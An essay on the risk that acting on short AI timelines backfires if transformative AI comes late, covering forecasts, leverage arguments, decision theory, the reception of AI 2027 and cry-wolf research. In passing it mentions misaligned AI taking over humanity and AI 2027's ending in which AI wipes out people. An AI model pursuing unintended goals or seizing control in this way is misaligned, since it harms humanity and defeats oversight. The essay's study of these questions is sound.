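# How acting on short AI timelines can backfire if timelines prove long

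## AI timelines and the case for acting as if they are short

AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, will arrive. Many people who work on the dangers of AI think transformative AI may be only a few years away. Some of them argue that people in the field should act as if it is, even if they think a later date is more likely, because their efforts would matter most if it arrived soon. Accepting this argument changes which careers, research projects, public messages and policies people choose. Some choices that make sense if transformative AI is three years away could do damage if it is twenty years away.

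The threshold for "transformative" AI is loosely defined. In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord describes it as the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), has put half of all people permanently out of work, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this point because plans that mature after it will probably run into severe disruption, so most need to produce results before then.

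"Short timelines" here means transformative AI within about five years, and "long timelines" means ten years or more. Ord credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with noticing that the meanings of these terms have shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign of it coming in the next 30. By those earlier definitions, many of today's sceptics would have been considered alarmists.

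### A distribution and not a date

A timeline here is a person's probability distribution over the years in which transformative AI might arrive. Ord takes his example from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then because the distribution has a long right tail. His median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. He put 10% on arrival within about a year and another 10% on a date more than 25 years away.

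No single year sums up that curve. It puts 28% of the probability in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Single numbers are also easily misunderstood. Ord expects almost anyone who hears "4 years" to understand something like "between three and five".

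Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone's should have roughly this shape. A person with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that equally informed people who disagree see things more clearly.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Published forecasts lie decades apart, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the early end, and it published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), published in June, points to much slower progress. It reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. In late November, *AI researchers debate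 what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher with longer timelines.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
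| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, on Patel's podcast | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, on Patel's podcast | Same | About 20% before 2029 |
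| Erdil, on Patel's podcast | Full automation | Median 2040 |

These dates can't be compared directly because they refer to different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to excel at one job, while the survey's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. That is a lower standard than beating the top experts. But the system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and over half the panel must agree that it exists. Each of these conditions makes the date later.

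The survey's headline median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, the experts give a 25% chance of AGI before 2039. Multiplying by the 80% chance they give to AGI arriving this century yields roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though combining panel medians in this way is crude. Even allowing for differences in definitions, people who expect AI to surpass the best human experts before 2029 have much shorter timelines than this panel.

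Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, AI systems find more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips and little new real-world data. This produces better AI systems, which find further improvements, and the cycle repeats many times. Ten years of progress might then fit into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. According to Patel, the two agreed that this is not a huge difference and that either number calls for a serious plan.

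Recent evidence has shortened many forecasts, some sharply. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' timelines had become only slightly shorter. Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, had until then put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all three expect one in 2027.

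Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. When Ord wrote, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045; his median for full automation is now 2040. Patel's median for AI that learns on the job as well as a human does was 2032, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year unless something slows development.

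The slower forecasters have a poor recent record as well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a good reason to discount a median of 2050, particularly one that predates METR's November findings.

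AI could still arrive late. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but still thinks people are updating too quickly. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything, because it may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR's findings do not bear on that doubt, and a record of underestimating progress over the last 18 months does not settle whether such a bottleneck exists. A deliberate slowdown could also lengthen timelines, though forecasters usually set this possibility aside. The AI Futures Project's prediction assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but its forecasters are calling for one. If they get it, AI may arrive late even though their model was right.

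### The leverage argument

A timeline deserves attention in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if that timeline is correct.

A two-way split shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives within five years, and let *L*ₛ and *L*ₗ be the good that a person's efforts could do if it arrives within that time or later. Short timelines then hold more of the person's expected impact whenever

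*p* × *L*ₛ > (1 − *p*) × *L*ₗ, or equivalently *L*ₛ / *L*ₗ > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. At *p* = 0.2 the ratio on the right is 4, so he would need to think his efforts more than four times as valuable in the short case for it to outweigh the long one. At even odds, any advantage is enough. The leverage argument therefore matters most for people who think short timelines unlikely, and the evidence of autumn 2026 has reduced the advantage it requires.

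The argument began in the AI safety community as an open question. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, posted on 5 November 2020, Kokotajlo (kokotajlod, 2020) wrote that his timelines had been shortening and that he and many colleagues were rethinking their priorities. He wondered whether there were general reasons, apart from probability, to favour plans for short timelines or for long ones. For example, safety may have had less attention if AI comes soon, so perhaps he should be "systematically more inclined to act as if timelines are short". He was very unsure how the considerations balanced and asked other people for theirs.

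In a 2026 reply to Ord's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but argued that most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of fully automated AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and added that short timelines have more leverage. The argument for focusing on short timelines, as summarized below, draws on the discussion since 2020.

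1. If transformative AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work counts for more.
2. The near future is easier to predict than the distant future, so work aimed at it is more likely to hit its target.
3. Short timelines carry a higher risk of catastrophe, so there is more harm to prevent.
4. Today's safety researchers are close to the companies that would build transformative AI if it came soon. Some work there. If it comes late, someone else may build it.
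5. Therefore people should give short timelines more weight than their bare probability warrants.

The premise that short-timeline scenarios are more neglected is the hardest to dispute, at least as a claim about numbers. A growing field will have done less by 2028 than by 2040, and governments and other funders will have had less time to join in. But this doesn't show that a given person can do anything useful so quickly. A senior researcher at a leading AI company can, while a first-year student mostly cannot and may be able to contribute more if timelines are long.

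Recent history supports the argument that the near future is easier to plan for. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer, the design they are based on, existed. A plan for 2035 has to remain useful through another nine years of similar change. If AI arrives in 2028, by contrast, the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably all be familiar. Greenblatt adds that people may reason with less bias about concrete, nearby problems. But work that closely fits today's companies and politics is also the most likely to lose its purpose if they change.

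The danger under short timelines gives people leverage only if they can reduce it. If catastrophe were certain, effort spent on those scenarios would achieve nothing, and if it were very unlikely, there would be little to prevent. Higher risk therefore strengthens the argument only for people who think catastrophe can still be averted. Greenblatt acknowledges that this part of the argument depends on his views about the level of risk and about which interventions work best.

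Closeness to the leading AI companies is the advantage that loses its value fastest. Ord can easily imagine that by 2035 an investment bubble will have burst and wiped out today's leaders, which would leave contacts inside those firms worth little. Being close to a decision also doesn't guarantee a researcher any say in it. How much this premise adds to the case depends on how often safety staff have changed what their employers do, which varies by company.

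Alongside these premises, proponents often argue that work for an early arrival of AI has to happen now, while work for a late one can wait until it is clear that AI is late. Forethought partly agrees but objects that some long-timeline work can't be postponed without loss. Its researchers also question whether people have more leverage overall if timelines are short, since longer timelines leave time for resources and understanding to grow.

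These arguments concern how much good people can do if AI comes soon. Whether to act on them also depends on what the same actions would do if AI comes late. Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones and to "generally not cause that much downside" there, though he says people should think about the downsides.

The case for acting as if timelines are short depends heavily on that claim. In the two-way split above, *L*ₗ stood for the good that effort could do if AI arrives late, but it can also be negative. Someone who bets on short timelines may then lose more than the chance to have done something else, and at *p* = 0.2 that loss would count four times as heavily as an equal gain in the short case. Ord suspects that parts of the AI safety community are already betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

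## What it means for a short-timeline bet to backfire

A bet on AI arriving early can go wrong in several ways. The work may prove useless because it suited the wrong date, or it may have displaced something better. It may also do damage that happens only because AI comes late, or damage that would have happened whenever AI came. People often confuse these outcomes, but only damage that depends on AI coming late is a backfire in the strict sense.

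A decision table helps distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes the usual layout, with a row for each thing a person could do and a column for each way the world could be. In the table below, the urgent plan has to produce results within about five years, while the patient plan takes ten years or more to do so. In each column, zero stands for the outcome if the person follows neither plan. The numbers are illustrative.

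| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent plan | +10 | −3 |
| Patient plan | +1 | +6 |

If AI comes late, the urgent planner ends up nine points behind the patient one. Six of those points are opportunity cost, the good the urgent planner gave up by not following the patient plan. Only the other three are a backfire, because they are damage that would not have happened if the urgent planner had done nothing.

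If the −3 were a 0, the urgent work would merely have been wasted. If it were a +2, some of the work would have carried over to the late world, as Greenblatt expects of most work aimed at short timelines, and the urgent planner would be only four points behind. Wasted effort doesn't always have an opportunity cost, since a person who wastes a year may have had nothing better to do. Useful work can also have a high opportunity cost if it crowds out something much more useful.

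Harm that occurs no matter when AI arrives lowers the score in both cells of the urgent row by the same amount. It is a reason against the action, but learning that AI will be late doesn't make the harm worse. It only means that the benefits meant to justify the harm may never arrive.

The distinction between opportunity cost and damage matters, even though a point lost to either counts the same in an expected-value calculation, partly because other people can make up for an opportunity cost. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies should focus more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree on the probabilities. Ord also favoured a balanced portfolio of work in an August podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. If enough people plan for the late world, it matters less that one urgent planner neglects it. Damage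 is harder to contain, because if urgent planners discredit the whole field, the patient planners' +6 shrinks too.

Delaney also argues that it is easier to switch from short timelines to long ones than the reverse, because if AI arrives late, there is time to make a new plan. This is a good answer to worries about wasted effort, and about opportunity cost where the work can wait. But it assumes that the urgent plan won't have changed conditions much by the time a new one is needed.

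A backfire doesn't prove that the bet was a mistake. On the numbers above, the urgent plan is still the better choice for anyone who gives an early arrival more than a 50% chance. Without the damage, that threshold would be 40%.

### Clark's "no regret" and "regretful" actions

In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he wanted to be more open about his belief that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current US presidency. But he worried about pushing for policies that made sense only if he was right.

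Everything Clark had advocated until then was "no regret", meaning useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040, such as building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI systems. A "regretful" action is one that people will probably regret if powerful AI turns out to be further off. Clark's examples include some strict rules for AI companies and loud public warnings about specific misuses of AI, perhaps with demonstrations. Such warnings might get policymakers' attention, but if the misuse never happens, whoever gave the warning looks alarmist and people take less notice of the next one.

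The same warnings may also give someone the idea for a misuse by describing it, a risk Clark thinks exists whether timelines are short or long. Better forecasts would help people judge the Chicken Little risk of raising a false alarm, but not the risk of inspiring a criminal.

Clark's "regretful" category is broader than backfire, since it covers expense and slower technological progress as well as damage. Even a "no regret" action, such as building evaluations, can take people away from other useful work. Clark also wrote that his no-regret actions would almost certainly fall short if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Anyone who takes only those actions may therefore be badly unprepared if timelines prove short, when preparation is most urgent.

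### Actions that change when AI arrives

Expected-value calculations like the one above usually assume that what a person does has no effect on which world they end up in. When that assumption is false, a table can mislead badly. For example, studying changes a student's chance of passing an exam. If she ignores this, she might conclude that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Causal decision theory, a formal account of rational choice, avoids this mistake by using probabilities that reflect what the act would cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

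Acting on short AI timelines can make them more or less likely to prove correct. A person who expects AI soon might join a leading AI company to make its systems safer, and end up helping it move faster. Another might campaign for a slowdown and get one. In both cases, the probability that justified the choice is no longer right after they act.

The payoff table leaves out most of this effect. It compares each plan with doing nothing in the same world and ignores how good the two worlds are to begin with. That is fine as long as both plans leave the odds alone. But if a plan moves a share δ of the probability from late to early, it also changes the expected value by

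δ × (*W*ₑ − *W*ₗ),

where *W*ₑ and *W*ₗ are how well things would go by default if AI came early or late. Suppose the late world is 200 points better. An urgent plan that raises the chance of an early arrival by five percentage points then costs about 10 points, which is as much as the plan gains when AI does come early.

Whether hastening AI is harmful may depend on when it would otherwise arrive. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a Forethought note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, estimates how valuable the future would be if AI research were fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming that AI doesn't take over. They put the value 30–50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and 55–90% higher for 2035 than for 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by 2045. On those numbers, bringing AI forward from 2035 to 2027 would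 be a serious loss, while bringing it forward from 2045 to 2035 could be a gain. They also think takeover is probably less likely if AI comes later, which counts against hastening it at all. They admit that many of their inputs are guesses.

"No regret" is therefore harder to apply than it looks. Clark's list includes advocating investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation. Such investment may be useful whenever powerful AI arrives, but it could also help companies build it sooner, which someone who fears an early arrival could regret.

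If a campaign to slow AI succeeds, AI arrives late, and the campaigners look as if they lost their bet on short timelines. They also bear any harm from having acted urgently. But that harm was part of getting the delay they wanted, so it would be unreasonable to judge the campaign a failure because of it alone.

### Three cases

A safety test suite built in haste would mostly be wasted effort if AI came late. Suppose researchers spend six months writing tests for dangerous behaviour in the models of 2027. If AI comes early, developers have some tests, which is probably better than none. If it comes late, the models will have changed and the tests will be out of date, so their value will be near zero. It may be slightly positive because, as Taylor and MacAskill point out, urgent work also builds a research community that can move on to other problems. The suite could still backfire if regulators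 wrote it into their rules and kept trusting it for years after it had stopped detecting anything. If it wrongly cleared a dangerous model in 2027, it would also do harm if AI came early.

A student who abandons a PhD for a job in AI safety incurs an opportunity cost. Ord's Forethought essay lists completing a PhD among the projects that can be very valuable, but only after a number of years. If AI comes late, the student will have done some useful work in the meantime, so the late cell is above zero, though perhaps well below what the doctorate would have made possible. Zero in the table means doing neither the PhD nor the job. Quitting may leave the world worse off than finishing the degree, but measuring against that baseline would make every opportunity cost a backfire.

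If hundreds of students quit their degrees, the field could lose more than it would from one embarrassing prediction. The loss depends largely on what the degree was for. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* describes a master's degree as a fairly flexible investment that is useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. By contrast, researchers preparing for a late arrival have to guess what AI development will look like by then, so a thesis written for long timelines can also turn out not to apply.

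A public prediction of when AI will arrive can backfire in the strict sense. If AI arrives in the predicted year, the forecaster was right and some people may have prepared. But if it doesn't, Ord warns, the public may write off the wider community along with the forecaster. The prediction would then do net harm, including to people who never named a date.

Much of that damage comes from naming a single year. In the comments on his Forethought essay, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wording keeps much of the urgency and is harder to discredit in 2031. Another commenter saw a case for publicising early dates anyway, because people may need warning of a serious risk even if it has less than a 50% chance of arriving that soon. Predictions can also change how likely AI is to arrive early, by attracting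 investment in AI or building support for a slowdown.

### Counter-wagers

People can also reverse the leverage argument and bet on the late world. Philosophers have long argued about a similar reversal of Pascal's wager. Pascal thought that even people who doubt God's existence should wager that he exists. If they are right, they gain eternal happiness, and if they are wrong, he wrote, "you lose nothing". He then imagined an opponent replying, "I may perhaps wager too much". People who disagree about whether urgent action does any harm if AI comes late are having much the same argument.

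The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." An infinite reward multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so a wager on a god who saves only Muslims looks as good as one on a god who saves only Christians. Not believing looks just as good if there might be a god who saves only sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him. Since these opposing wagers are equally good, Pascal's reasoning gives no basis for choosing among them.

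A mere possibility isn't enough to cancel a wager, though. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager* (2018), imagines an urn with a million marbles, all black except one. One lottery ticket wins if a black marble comes out, and another wins if the white one does. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, but the first is obviously better. Duncan therefore replaces the infinite reward with an extremely large finite one, *H*. Christian belief then beats non-belief whenever

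*p*(Christian) − *p*(sceptic) > *f* / *H*,

where the two probabilities are those of a god who saves Christians and a god who saves sceptics, and *f* sums up the ordinary worldly stakes. Because *H* is so large, the right-hand side is practically zero, and all that matters is which god is more probable. Duncan thinks Pascal's defenders can't show that theirs is, so he accepts the objection in this modest form.

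The leverage argument doesn't depend on infinite stakes or tiny probabilities, so pointing out that AI might come late does not cancel it. A counter-wager is an argument of the same form for the opposite action, based on the stakes in a different scenario. To build one from long timelines, a person has to identify something valuable that depends on what people do now even if AI comes late, because work that can wait is no reason to neglect the possibility that AI comes early. They also have to show that the urgent plan gives up or damages that thing, because if one plan works equally well in both cases, there is no conflict to resolve.

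If a person's efforts could do as much good in the late world as in the early one, the better bet is whichever world is more likely, as with Duncan's lottery tickets. For a counter-wager to persuade someone who thinks AI will probably come early, more has to be at stake if it comes late. The more confident that person is of an early arrival, the bigger the difference has to be.

Delaney describes one possible case for betting on long timelines as "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for planning around the cards that could still save the hand. If early AI almost certainly ends in disaster, humanity survives mostly in worlds where AI comes late, and effort may do more good there. Delaney also gives an opposite argument for people who think disaster is unlikely. Much of the danger they see lies in unusually short timelines, so they have reason to work on those. Two people can therefore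 agree that early AI is more dangerous and still bet in opposite directions, because they disagree about how dangerous it is. Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on short timelines a bit stronger overall and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving.

Taylor and MacAskill's case for focusing on longer timelines relies partly on the growth of the effective altruism community, a movement that funds much AI safety work. They estimate that it has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it roughly two to six times as large. They also expect the future to be worth more if AI comes in 2035. So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI comes in 2035 would need to cut it by as much as 1.5 points if AI comes in 2027 to have more leverage in the earlier scenario.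 They think experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly do this, but they are less convinced about funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry.

Those arguments concern how much good people could do if AI comes late. A counter-wager can instead be based on the harm that urgent action would do in that case. If the harm is large enough, the counter-wager holds even if patient work would achieve little. It could also apply to the experienced researchers whom Taylor and MacAskill would steer towards short timelines, since people who are well placed to help if AI comes early could still do harm if it comes late.

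## Lost credibility when predicted dates pass

People who object to announcing short timelines often bring up the boy who cried wolf. If AI comes late, the predicted dates will pass, and people may ignore later warnings when the danger is real. The objection has four premises, all about a world where AI comes late.

1. Audiences hear a date, even if the forecaster gave a distribution.
2. The date passes quietly, with nothing dramatic enough to excuse the forecast.
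3. People blame everyone who worried about AI, including those who never named a date.
4. The lost trust reduces the community's influence when it needs that influence.

The full harm requires all four conditions to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of the full harm would be about 24%. They probably aren't independent, because a public that remembers a single year is also more likely to notice when that year passes. This correlation raises the chance of the full harm.

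### How *AI 2027* became a prediction

*AI 2027* is the best test case so far. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published it in April 2025 as a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon surpasses humans at everything. In the darker of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030. The story reached a much larger audience than most writing on AI safety, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

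The year in *AI 2027*'s title was roughly the one its authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median at publication as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 only two months before the scenario came out. He has since written that a title without a year would have been better.

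The two medians moved later over the next nine months, then earlier over the following ten. The milestone in this table is Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the forecasters reported only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Events compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
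| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Scenario published |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | — |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Somewhat slower |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | — |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | About 65% of the pace |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | About 70–90% of the pace |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (group's range) | Same | AI's speed-up of research five months ahead |

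Journalists covered the story in January 2026, after the project released a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from the Guardian, described an expert who had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". An article in Inc., *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), began: "Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027." It gave 2034 as his new date for superintelligence.

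Kokotajlo had made no such prediction, and the AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode (the most likely year) with the new model's output at median settings, which made the revision look bigger than it was. Several also treated the date on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, while a reader of the Inc. article would have seen a delay of seven years.

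The forecasters were partly responsible for this. They put a year in the title, gave little prominence to their medians and let the website open with Lifland's numbers. Others in the field gave no probability distribution at all. In *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told an interviewer, "We’re two years away from something we could lose control over", which an audience would be right to understand as a date.

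So there is good evidence that journalists heard the predicted dates, but it is less clear that the general public did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 forecasters' predictions for 2025. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. When Lifland and colleagues graded *AI 2027* in August, they likewise counted public attention to AI as its biggest predictive error.

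A failed prediction can damage trust only among people who heard it. The audience for *AI 2027* is probably mostly journalists, officials and people who work on AI. That limits the damage but concentrates it among the people with the most say over policy.

### Whether 2027 will pass quietly

In April, about three months after the reported delay, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts for an Automated Coder earlier. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

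By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some predicted events had not happened. For example, the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. But at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would still arrive in mid-2027. After METR's findings about Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

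Journalists also remained interested. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. It was too hasty to conclude in January that *AI 2027* had been discredited.

If transformative AI doesn't arrive in 2027, people looking back from January 2028 will still have seen AI do a great deal, so the comparison with a boy who saw no wolf at all is a poor one. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In September Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, while *AI 2027* had forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company.

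How much credibility forecasters lose when a predicted date passes also depends on why AI is late. AI might automate AI research but then stall in fields where data is slow to collect, as Tadepalli thinks possible. The forecasters would then have been wrong about superintelligence but right about much else. People will probably be much less forgiving if AI is late because investors lose confidence and funding runs out.

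The forecasts of November 2026 put more credibility at risk than the original scenario did. In 2025 the authors could truthfully say that 2027 was only one plausible year. Now all of them expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If 2027 passes with neither, they can't say that journalists mistook their most likely year for their median estimate.

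Some analysts attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI, citing informal polls in which its staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep using the latest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli translates this into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

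Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and he criticises plans that have no fallback if the year passes without it. Whether it does won't be known until the end of 2027, and some people have proposed that the community reassess its views in 2028.

### Who gets the blame

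Critics blamed the whole AI safety community before any of its predicted dates had passed. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, reports that many people had expected GPT-5 to be a big step towards AGI and were disappointed when OpenAI released it in August 2025. After the release, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

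*AI 2027* had come out only four months earlier, and the year in its title was still well over a year away. GPT-5 fell short of expectations set largely by OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a PhD in every subject. Yet Sacks and Krishnan criticized people who warn about AI. This strongly supports the premise that blame spreads. It also means a community can lose credibility over a product launch it had nothing to do with, so keeping quiet about dates only partly protects it.

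The word "doomer" makes it easy to treat very different views as one. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, mostly criticises people who said AGI was close, and he warns of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive. But he also quotes, with approval, the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the predictions of "the doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Many people covered by that label never shared the timelines Marcus objects to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, said in the MIT Technology Review interviews that his case "isn’t about imminence".

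It is harder to tell whether the community lost influence as a result. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, three months before *AI 2027* and seven months before GPT-5 came out. The failed forecast did give officials who already wanted fewer rules a better argument to use on people who were undecided. Kokotajlo said in the same set of interviews that AI policy seemed to be getting worse, but the article also lists recent progress, including California's AI safety law and new interest in the risks among members of Congress.

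The January 2026 coverage was also less damaging than it might have been. The Irish Examiner still called Kokotajlo "a leading artificial intelligence expert" in the sentence about his change of mind. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented the revision as good news. Forecasters who publish regular updates may get some credit for being open to evidence, but they may also look indecisive, especially to a reader who sees one headline in January and the opposite one in November.

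### What false alarms do to trust

Testing directly whether a failed AI forecast reduces trust would mean showing people a forecast, letting it fail, and measuring how much they trusted the next one. The closest large body of evidence comes from weather warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which gives researchers many cases to study.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used a regression model of deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different shares of false alarms. All else equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. These effects are large, and death counts don't depend on people remembering what they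 did. But the data don't show whether people ignored warnings, and areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for reasons the model left out.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) avoids that problem with an experiment. Over a series of trials, 354 participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. If they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. Groups that got more false alarms followed the advice less often. The effect was statistically significant but moderate. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms didn't help, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast did. This fits the finding in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* that false alarms do more damage to unequivocal warnings than to probabilistic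 ones.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect. The study compared answers from four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, conducted in the summer of 2016, with each county's record of warnings over the previous five years. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted neither whether residents said they had taken protective action nor how common they thought false alarms were. People generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, possibly because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also respond more to warnings.

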